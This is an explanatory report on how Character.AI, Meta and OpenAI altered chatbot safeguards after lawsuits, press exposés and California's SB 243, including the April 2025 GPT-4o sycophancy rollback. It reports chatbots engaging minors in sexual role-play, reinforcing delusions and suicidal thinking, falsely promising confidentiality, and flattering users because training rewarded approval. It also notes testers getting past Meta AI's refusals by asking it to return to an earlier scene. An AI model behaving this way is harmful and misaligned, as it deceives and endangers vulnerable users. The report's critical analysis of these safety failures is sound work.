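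His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024, and the New York Times published a long account the next day. Her complaint alleged that the chatbot had drawn Setzer into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Other families later filed their own suits.

| Date of announcement | What had just happened | What Character.AI changed |
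|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Safety notices: a suicide hotline pop-up, a reminder after an hour's use and a clearer disclaimer |
| 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families sued that week | A separate, more cautious model for teenagers |
| 25 March 2025 | The suits were still in court | Weekly activity reports for parents |
| 29 October 2025 | More suits in September, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November |

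The notices were the quickest change, announced on the day of the lawsuit, though at least one was already in use. The Times reported that some users were already getting the hotline pop-up, triggered by certain phrases about self-harm, but that it had not been active when Setzer died. Character.AI had therefore added the pop-up after his death but before the case became public, possibly because it knew that a lawsuit or an article was coming.

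Character.AI's model for teenagers was a more serious attempt to change what characters say than the notices, which only interrupt a conversation. The company tuned the model to avoid romantic and suggestive replies, and filtered both the user's messages and the model's answers. It also stopped teenagers from editing a character's replies, which users had been able to do to steer a conversation.

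The Texas suits probably didn't prompt this model, although it came out in the same week. The company said it had spent the past month developing the model, so the work must have begun after Garcia's suit but before the Texas suits. The Texas suits may have brought the announcement forward.

The parental reports were the weakest of the four. Parents got a weekly email with the average time their teenager spent on the app and the characters the teenager talked to most, but not the content of the conversations. The teenager also had to enter the parent's email address to start the reports, so one who wanted to hide the app could choose not to enter it.

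In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI's teenage version. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so the rate may not describe a typical teenager's experience. Still, the test took place long after the December patch and recorded sexual and romantic talk, which the patch was supposed to prevent.

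The ban came the following month. Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then gradually lowered the limit, reaching zero on 25 November. Teenagers could still use the app to make stories and videos. Because adults could still chat, this is a restriction rather than a withdrawal.

Unusually, the company's announcement named outside pressure as a reason, citing recent news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had ordered Character.AI, Meta and five other companies to explain how they protected children. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI also had relatively little to lose, because by its own count under-18s made up less than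 a tenth of its users.

### How the app decides who is a child

For the first three changes, Character.AI relied on the birth date users entered. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date got the adult model, and their parents got no report. A ban makes this problem worse because it gives teenagers a much stronger reason to lie about their age.

The company therefore added a model that estimates a user's age from signals such as which characters the person talks to, and combined it with outside tools. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a selfie or, if that fails, an official document. Making the system stricter would catch more teenagers but would also require more adults to submit a selfie to keep using the app.

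The CBS programme *60 Minutes* tested the ban in early December 2025, within two weeks of it taking full effect. Its reporters found that a child could easily lie about their age and reach the adult version, which still had open-ended chats. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep talking for as long as they liked. A new account gives an age model little behaviour to analyse, so the system might have caught a real teenager later, but for the first few conversations the ban depended on users being honest about their age.

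State attorneys general raised a similar concern almost a year later. They considered the limits incomplete and feared that people could get around them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Measuring how many minors the check stops would help settle this, but no public measurement seems to exist.

Accounts registered to minors remained after the ban. The states' November 2026 count put them at more than 2.1 million of over 21 million American accounts, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. Many may be dormant or belong to teenagers who only make stories. The count also excludes minors who registered as adults, the group that matters most for judging the ban.

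Jones cites another outside test, by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, in which a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". Character.AI uses conversations to train its models, according to its own documentation. That promise could mislead an adult as easily as a child, so keeping children out of the chats would not fix the problem.

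### Lawsuits, states and a bankruptcy

In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That made a trial much more likely. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Jones reports that hers ended in October with a settlement and dismissal, so no jury will decide whether the app contributed to Setzer's death.

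Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and both its founders in a complaint dated 8 January 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes five counts and a demand for $2,000 per wilful violation. The company could still be penalised for its conduct before the ban. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that some characters came from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by 7 December 2026.

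Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's position that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. According to Koebler's figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats, computing power cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company had cut computing costs to about $7 million a month, still more than its highest monthly revenue. These accounts don't support the view that publicity and lawsuits alone destroyed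 the company.

Character.AI had adopted the ban voluntarily, so a new owner could drop it. Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court for protections in any sale and set nine conditions for whoever acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company then offered to bidders contained none of the nine.

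The first bidder for the app was a new company called Smirks and Pangs. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret until the judge made it name them as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

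The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. If the court approves, those teenagers would lose their accounts altogether, which goes further than the ban. But the exclusion applies only to accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors, and it doesn't stop the buyer from letting teenagers sign up again. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

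### Two exposures of Meta's chatbots

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and characters with their own personalities, some created by users. On 26 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published the results of hundreds of test conversations with both. The bots, including some that used licensed celebrity voices, had taken part in sexual role-play with testers who said they were minors. The Journal also reported that Meta employees had warned about this internally.

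On 14 August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal content standards for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what the bots could acceptably say. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Jeff Horwitz wrote both this story and the Journal's, having moved to Reuters in between.

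| | Wall Street Journal, April 2025 | Reuters, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Test conversations | Internal rules that Meta confirmed as genuine |
| Meta's first reply | The tests were "manufactured" and unlike normal use | The examples were "erroneous", and Meta had removed them |
| Changed before publication | Accounts registered to minors lost access to sexual role-play with Meta AI, and Meta curbed explicit talk in celebrity voices | Meta deleted the passages that allowed romantic talk with children |
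| Changed afterwards | No major change reported before August | Retraining announced after 15 days, parental controls after 64 days, pause on characters for teenagers after 162 days |
| Official reaction | Limited | A Senate inquiry the next day and a letter from 44 attorneys general after 11 days |

In both cases, Meta acted after the reporter presented the findings to it but before the public knew about them. Apple seems to have done the same with Talkie. The Journal's tests changed the product faster, because deleting a rule changes a policy but doesn't by itself alter what a chatbot says.

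That early change was also incomplete. When the Journal tested again before publishing, the assistant often refused at first, but testers could get past the refusal by asking it to return to the earlier scene. The assistant still entered romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage. The block on minors' accounts did not cover children who had registered as adults.

On 29 August Meta said it was training its bots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers, and to direct them to expert help where appropriate. It also limited teenagers to a smaller group of characters. Meta described these as interim measures.

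In October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents switch off private chats with characters, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). Most parents never got to use these controls on the existing characters, because Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it would remove teenagers' access to all of those characters worldwide "in the coming weeks".

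The pause on teenagers' access to Meta's AI characters covers people who give a teenager's birth date and people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction system flags as likely teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. It doesn't cover Meta AI, the assistant that the Journal had tested, so a 15-year-old can still have long conversations with it.

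Meta gave an engineering reason for the pause. It said it preferred to build parental controls into new characters instead of adding them to the old ones, according to LatestLY's *Meta to temporarily pause AI character access for teens*. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the planned replacements would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. These limits would make the characters much closer to homework helpers than to companions.

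Meta's announcements later in 2026 dealt with parental supervision of the assistant, and by October there was no sign that characters for teenagers had returned. In July, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) covered a plan for alerts. On 5 October, Meta extended a supervision tool, introduced elsewhere in April, to its separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) explains that parents can see the topics their teenager asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. They can also replace the default "13+" setting with a stricter one.

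This is more informative than Character.AI's email was, because topics can reveal problems that minutes of use can't. But it has the same basic limitation, since a parent has to turn supervision on, and the children at most risk may have parents who don't know the chats exist.

### Why the document drew the larger response

The document took away Meta's best defence, that a tester had spent hours pushing a bot into saying something no ordinary user would see. This is sometimes true when a company says it, but Meta couldn't say it about its own rulebook, particularly after confirming that the document was genuine. The Journal's earlier article also had evidence that people inside Meta knew of the problem, but it came largely from unnamed employees, whose accounts Meta could dispute.

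However, the document was weaker evidence of harm than the Journal's tests, because it showed what Meta's staff would accept from a chatbot, while the tests recorded what the chatbots did. The April story on the tests would have been more useful to a parent deciding whether to let a child use Meta AI, but the August story on the document would have helped a senator or a state's lawyer more because it pointed to particular people and decisions.

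The Senate inquiry can't explain the first change, because Meta deleted the passages before Reuters published its first story, and Senator Josh Hawley announced the inquiry the day after publication. The inquiry could have contributed to the retraining two weeks later, but so could several other events. Reuters published a second story on 14 August, about a 76-year-old man who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real. The 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies on 25 August. On 28 August the Washington Post reported tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which Meta AI had helped teenage accounts plan suicide.

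The subjects of the retraining suggest that it was a response to the last of these. The rules in the main Reuters story concerned romance, race and false medical information, whereas three of the four subjects that Meta named on 29 August were suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta announced the training one day after the Post's story, so the work must have been under way already, but Common Sense Media had presumably shown Meta its results before publishing them. So at least part of the change that came after Reuters reported on the rulebook was probably a response to a different exposure.

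Pressure on Meta had grown further in the five months before the pause. Parents, including Garcia, had testified to Hawley's subcommittee in September. In November, Character.AI had shown that a companion app could exclude teenagers, which made it harder for Meta, a much larger company, to explain why it didn't. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* connects the pause to criticism of the flirtatious chats. YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen’s access to AI characters* (2026) stresses that it came a week before a trial in New Mexico. YPulse describes that case as one about social media addiction, but the state's lawsuit centred on the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. Either way, Meta had good reason to stop offering teenagers romantic chatbots before the trial began.

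In August 2026, Meta settled with attorneys general across the country over alleged harm to minors on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement could cost up to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). It came too late to have caused the pause, but Meta had been defending related cases for years.

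Proof that the rules had been approved most plausibly explains why the political reaction was so fast and large and why Meta deleted the rules immediately, while accumulated pressure most plausibly explains the pause. If the document alone had been enough, Meta would have had little reason to wait until January. A weakness of this comparison is that the second exposure always benefits from the first. If Reuters had published the rules in April and the Journal its tests in August, the tests might have drawn the larger response.

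### SB 243: from a lawsuit to a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 243 turned some of these voluntary changes into requirements. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia testified in support of it. The Reuters story and a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, increased support for the bill that August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

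The law applies to "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. As enacted, it requires an operator to do the following:

- Tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was human.
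- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Without a protocol, the operator may not offer the chatbot.
- Remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
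- Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027, including how many crisis referrals it made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A company's promise gives users much less protection. If Character.AI had removed its hotline pop-up in 2025, users would have had no specific right to get it back.

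The legal duties are modest. Character.AI's reminder already appeared after one hour in October 2024, so the legal minimum of three hours is weaker than the company's first measure. Much of the "romantic or sensual" talk that Meta's rules allowed would probably also remain lawful, because the ban covers explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct, and flirtatious messages to children often contain neither.

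The word "knows" is another weak point. The law doesn't require operators to verify ages, so the extra protections for minors may not reach a child who registers as an adult. It could also discourage companies from checking ages, since an operator has fewer duties to a minor if it doesn't know the user's age. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of companion chatbots.

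SB 243 also covers companies that never had a scandal, and it will apply to any future owner of Character.AI. That owner will need a suicide-prevention protocol for its Californian users and will have to remind known minors to take breaks, but the law does not require it to keep those minors out of the chats.

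## ChatGPT: a flattering model and users in crisis

OpenAI's ChatGPT has drawn many of the same complaints about vulnerable users as Character.AI and Meta's chatbots, but it is a general assistant with far more users, and OpenAI has kept it open to teenagers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then reversed it within days. After reports that long conversations with ChatGPT had reinforced some users' delusions or contributed to suicides, OpenAI took between several weeks and a year to make changes.

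The two failures are related. A chatbot that agrees too readily is annoying when a user shares a poor business plan, but it can be dangerous when a user believes that strangers are controlling their thoughts.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for almost a year when OpenAI rolled out a new version of it on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as "noticeably more sycophantic". As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

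OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Nobody outside OpenAI could have exposed the fault before the release, so the response time was three days at most. The rollback counts as a patch because GPT-4o stayed available throughout.

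### How user feedback rewarded flattery

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found the explanation "relatively thin", and the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". Three days later, OpenAI published a second account, which explained how feedback enters training.

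OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses to many prompts, rates them, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. Each rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A useful signal can do damage when it counts for too much. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an honest reply about a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If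 approval makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI thought the new reward signal had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. It also suspected other parts of the update, including changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test that separated the effects, so the new signal is a plausible but unproven main cause.

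### What the testers noticed

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests and done well in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

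OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the quantitative results. It went with the quantitative results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much the same information that OpenAI had just used as a reward. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers provided a more independent check.

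OpenAI then announced several changes to its release rules:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can now block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

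Outsiders can easily check only the last of these policy changes. If a tester's doubts stopped a launch, the public would probably never hear about it. The rules also left gaps. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but it did not announce until October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

### Users bring GPT-4o back

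In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers and that the model was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative writing to another model.

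Public pressure helped to remove a flattering version of GPT-4o in April, but in August it brought back a milder version that many people still found too eager to please. OpenAI made both reversals quickly because it could switch the older model back on.

The August protests showed that some customers wanted GPT-4o back, but they were poor evidence of whether the model was safe for them. People who depend on a chatbot have a strong reason to demand its return, while people it has harmed may not realise it or may not want to say so publicly. Days before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

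OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day and that newer models had improved. The percentage understates the remaining demand, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work*, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

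Some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still reach the model through the API, the service that lets other programs use it. A determined user could therefore keep talking to GPT-4o without the safeguards built into ChatGPT.

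OpenAI also had a legal reason to retire the model, although it didn't cite one. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits on 6 November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

### Reports of delusion and suicide

In early May 2025, Rolling Stone wrote about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the April update had made such cases much worse, but the pattern was not new. In June, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill described more people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling". Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published on 30 July. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of reports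 grew from a few to a great many that summer.

OpenAI's first visible change came on 4 August, when it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows a pop-up that asks whether it is a good time for a break and offers a button to keep chatting. A user can dismiss it with one tap. The reminders came about seven weeks after Hill's article and three months after Rolling Stone's.

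No single exposure clearly prompted the reminders. Popchanovska and colleagues found them reported in a news article about a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as vulnerable adolescents and got dangerous advice from ChatGPT. The article presents the reminders as a response to wider criticism of how ChatGPT handled people in distress, not to the study.

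Three weeks later the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son detailed instructions, romanticised suicide and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that they also alleged OpenAI's system had flagged 377 messages. If that is correct, the system had detected messages about suicide many times, and OpenAI's main failure was in how it responded to them.

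OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the New York Times reported the suit. The company referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Raine and admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, the chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. Microsoft had found a similar weakness in Bing's chatbot in 2023. OpenAI also admitted that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block the reply.

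ChatGPT did not change on the day of the post, but in it OpenAI promised parental controls and better handling of long conversations, and raised the idea of letting users name an emergency contact. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

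| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Time from the report of the Raine suit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break | 22 days before |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with quiet hours and some safety alerts | 5 weeks at most |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 update for conversations with people in distress | 38 days |
| January 2026 | Age prediction, which gives suspected minors the under-18 settings | 4 to 5 months |
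| 7 May 2026 | Trusted Contact, which may notify a person chosen by an adult user | 254 days |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings and study features | 357 days |

The Raine suit can't have started all of this work. OpenAI had already consulted more than 90 physicians by 4 August and was already working on the October update when it published its post. The parental controls are the change most likely to have resulted from the case, because OpenAI did not mention them on 4 August but promised them on the day of the suit. Even so, there were other pressures to add them. Character.AI, for instance, had introduced its reports for parents in March.

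The cause of the later changes is harder to identify. OpenAI faced many more lawsuits by the time its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that feature. In May 2026, OpenAI also released an update to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, a problem it had described on the day of the Raine suit. It limited that work to self-harm and harm to others.

### Why the rollback was faster

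In April OpenAI knew which GPT-4o update had introduced the flattery and could fix the problem by returning users to a recent earlier version. It could quickly see whether this had worked because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations.

Returning to an earlier version would not have solved the problem for users in crisis, because some of the reported cases predated the April update and the older GPT-4o was also at fault. OpenAI first had to decide what a good response to a delusional or suicidal person looks like, then train the model to give it. Clinicians often disagree about this. When OpenAI later asked them whether particular responses were acceptable, they reached the same conclusion only 71–77% of the time.

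Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are also rare, appearing in about 0.05% of messages by OpenAI's estimate. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. False alarms may be tolerable if they only make the chatbot more careful. They matter much more if they go to a parent, who may learn something the child said in confidence or start ignoring alarms after several false ones.

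Parental controls and Trusted Contact also needed new ways to link accounts and send notifications. Trusted Contact uses trained reviewers as well as software. These practical difficulties make some delay reasonable.

But OpenAI also chose slow remedies. Microsoft had capped Bing's conversations within days, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat a month after announcing the ban. OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations and could have capped their length too. A cap would have annoyed the many people who use long conversations for work, and it might have cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. Those are real objections, but they make the slow pace partly a decision about which users to inconvenience.

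### The claimed 65–80% reduction

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 update and related safeguards had cut undesired responses by an estimated 65–80% compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The estimate is based on recent real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines an undesired response as one that does not fully comply with the company's "taxonomies", which are guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad responses.

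OpenAI made two other comparisons. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and software graded the old and new versions of GPT-5 on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

| Subject | Fewer undesired responses in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliance in automated tests, August to October |
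|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three methods showed an improvement, so it is unlikely that the update had no effect. The clinicians found a much smaller one, a 39% reduction in poor responses, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A 25% reduction followed by a 65% reduction would be a total reduction of about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians rated deliberately difficult cases, so their figure need not match this one, but the gap is a good reason not to apply the headline number to the hardest conversations.

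The automated tests may exaggerate the improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model should do better on questions chosen because an older model answered them badly, even without much general improvement. The failure rate fell by 89% and 94% on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, compared with 44% and 47% on two older self-harm tests in the same document.

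The headline figure also leaves out several things that a parent or regulator would want to know:

- **The actual failure rate.** A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI gave neither starting point for real conversations.
- **The severity of the failures.** An answer that lacks a recommended referral and one that encourages self-harm can both fall short of full compliance.
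- **The conversations that OpenAI's software missed.** OpenAI acknowledged that its system has to trade missed cases against false alarms.
- **Teenagers.** The figures do not separate minors from adults.
- **What happened to the users.** A better reply may help someone, but OpenAI did not measure whether fewer people harmed themselves.

OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. This is a sensible way to teach consistent behaviour, but it can't reveal mistakes in the taxonomies themselves. If a taxonomy omitted a warning sign, the model could miss that sign and still get full marks.

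OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Kirgis and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million that October, so the percentages would represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

### Outside tests of the safeguards

Kirgis and colleagues provide a partial check on OpenAI's account. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants graded each ChatGPT reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, after allowing for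 severity.

That supports the claim that newer versions of ChatGPT were better for these users. The researchers compared two whole models, so their results don't show how much the October update contributed. GPT-5 still flattered users, rarely challenged them, and suggested outside help about as often as GPT-4o did. The test covered only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

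The study also shows that API tests can mislead outsiders who are checking for fixes. Researchers usually test models through the API because they can automate it. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 behaved better through the API. An API test alone would therefore have overstated how much ordinary users gained from the new model. When the researchers tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely.

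The main outside test of the teenage safeguards was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play, as promised, but other protections failed:

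- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.
- ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage settings, even after the user claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

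Reporters had found a similar weakness in Character.AI's age check. OpenAI's system looks at how old an account is, when and how the person uses it, what they discuss and what age they give, so it should have easily caught a stated age of 13.

OpenAI disputed the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's argument that most of the testing may have taken place "before activation of parental controls was complete". That could explain the missing alerts, but it doesn't easily explain the missed crisis referrals, which depend on what the chatbot tells the teenager. The Institute had also confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode. Common Sense Media has a possible conflict of interest because it receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies, but that funding would hardly motivate such a harsh rating.

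### The state lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these suits shared lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better seen as one coordinated action than as eight independent judgements about ChatGPT. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week.

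The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to control AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

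The states also argue that flattery and imitation of human emotion by some of OpenAI's models helped keep people using the product and make them dependent on it. OpenAI described the April 2025 update as a training mistake and reversed it, which is evidence against the idea that the company wanted as much flattery as possible. Its decision to bring back GPT-4o in August at customers' request is more awkward, because it had already admitted that the model could miss signs of dependency.

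OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. It also offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

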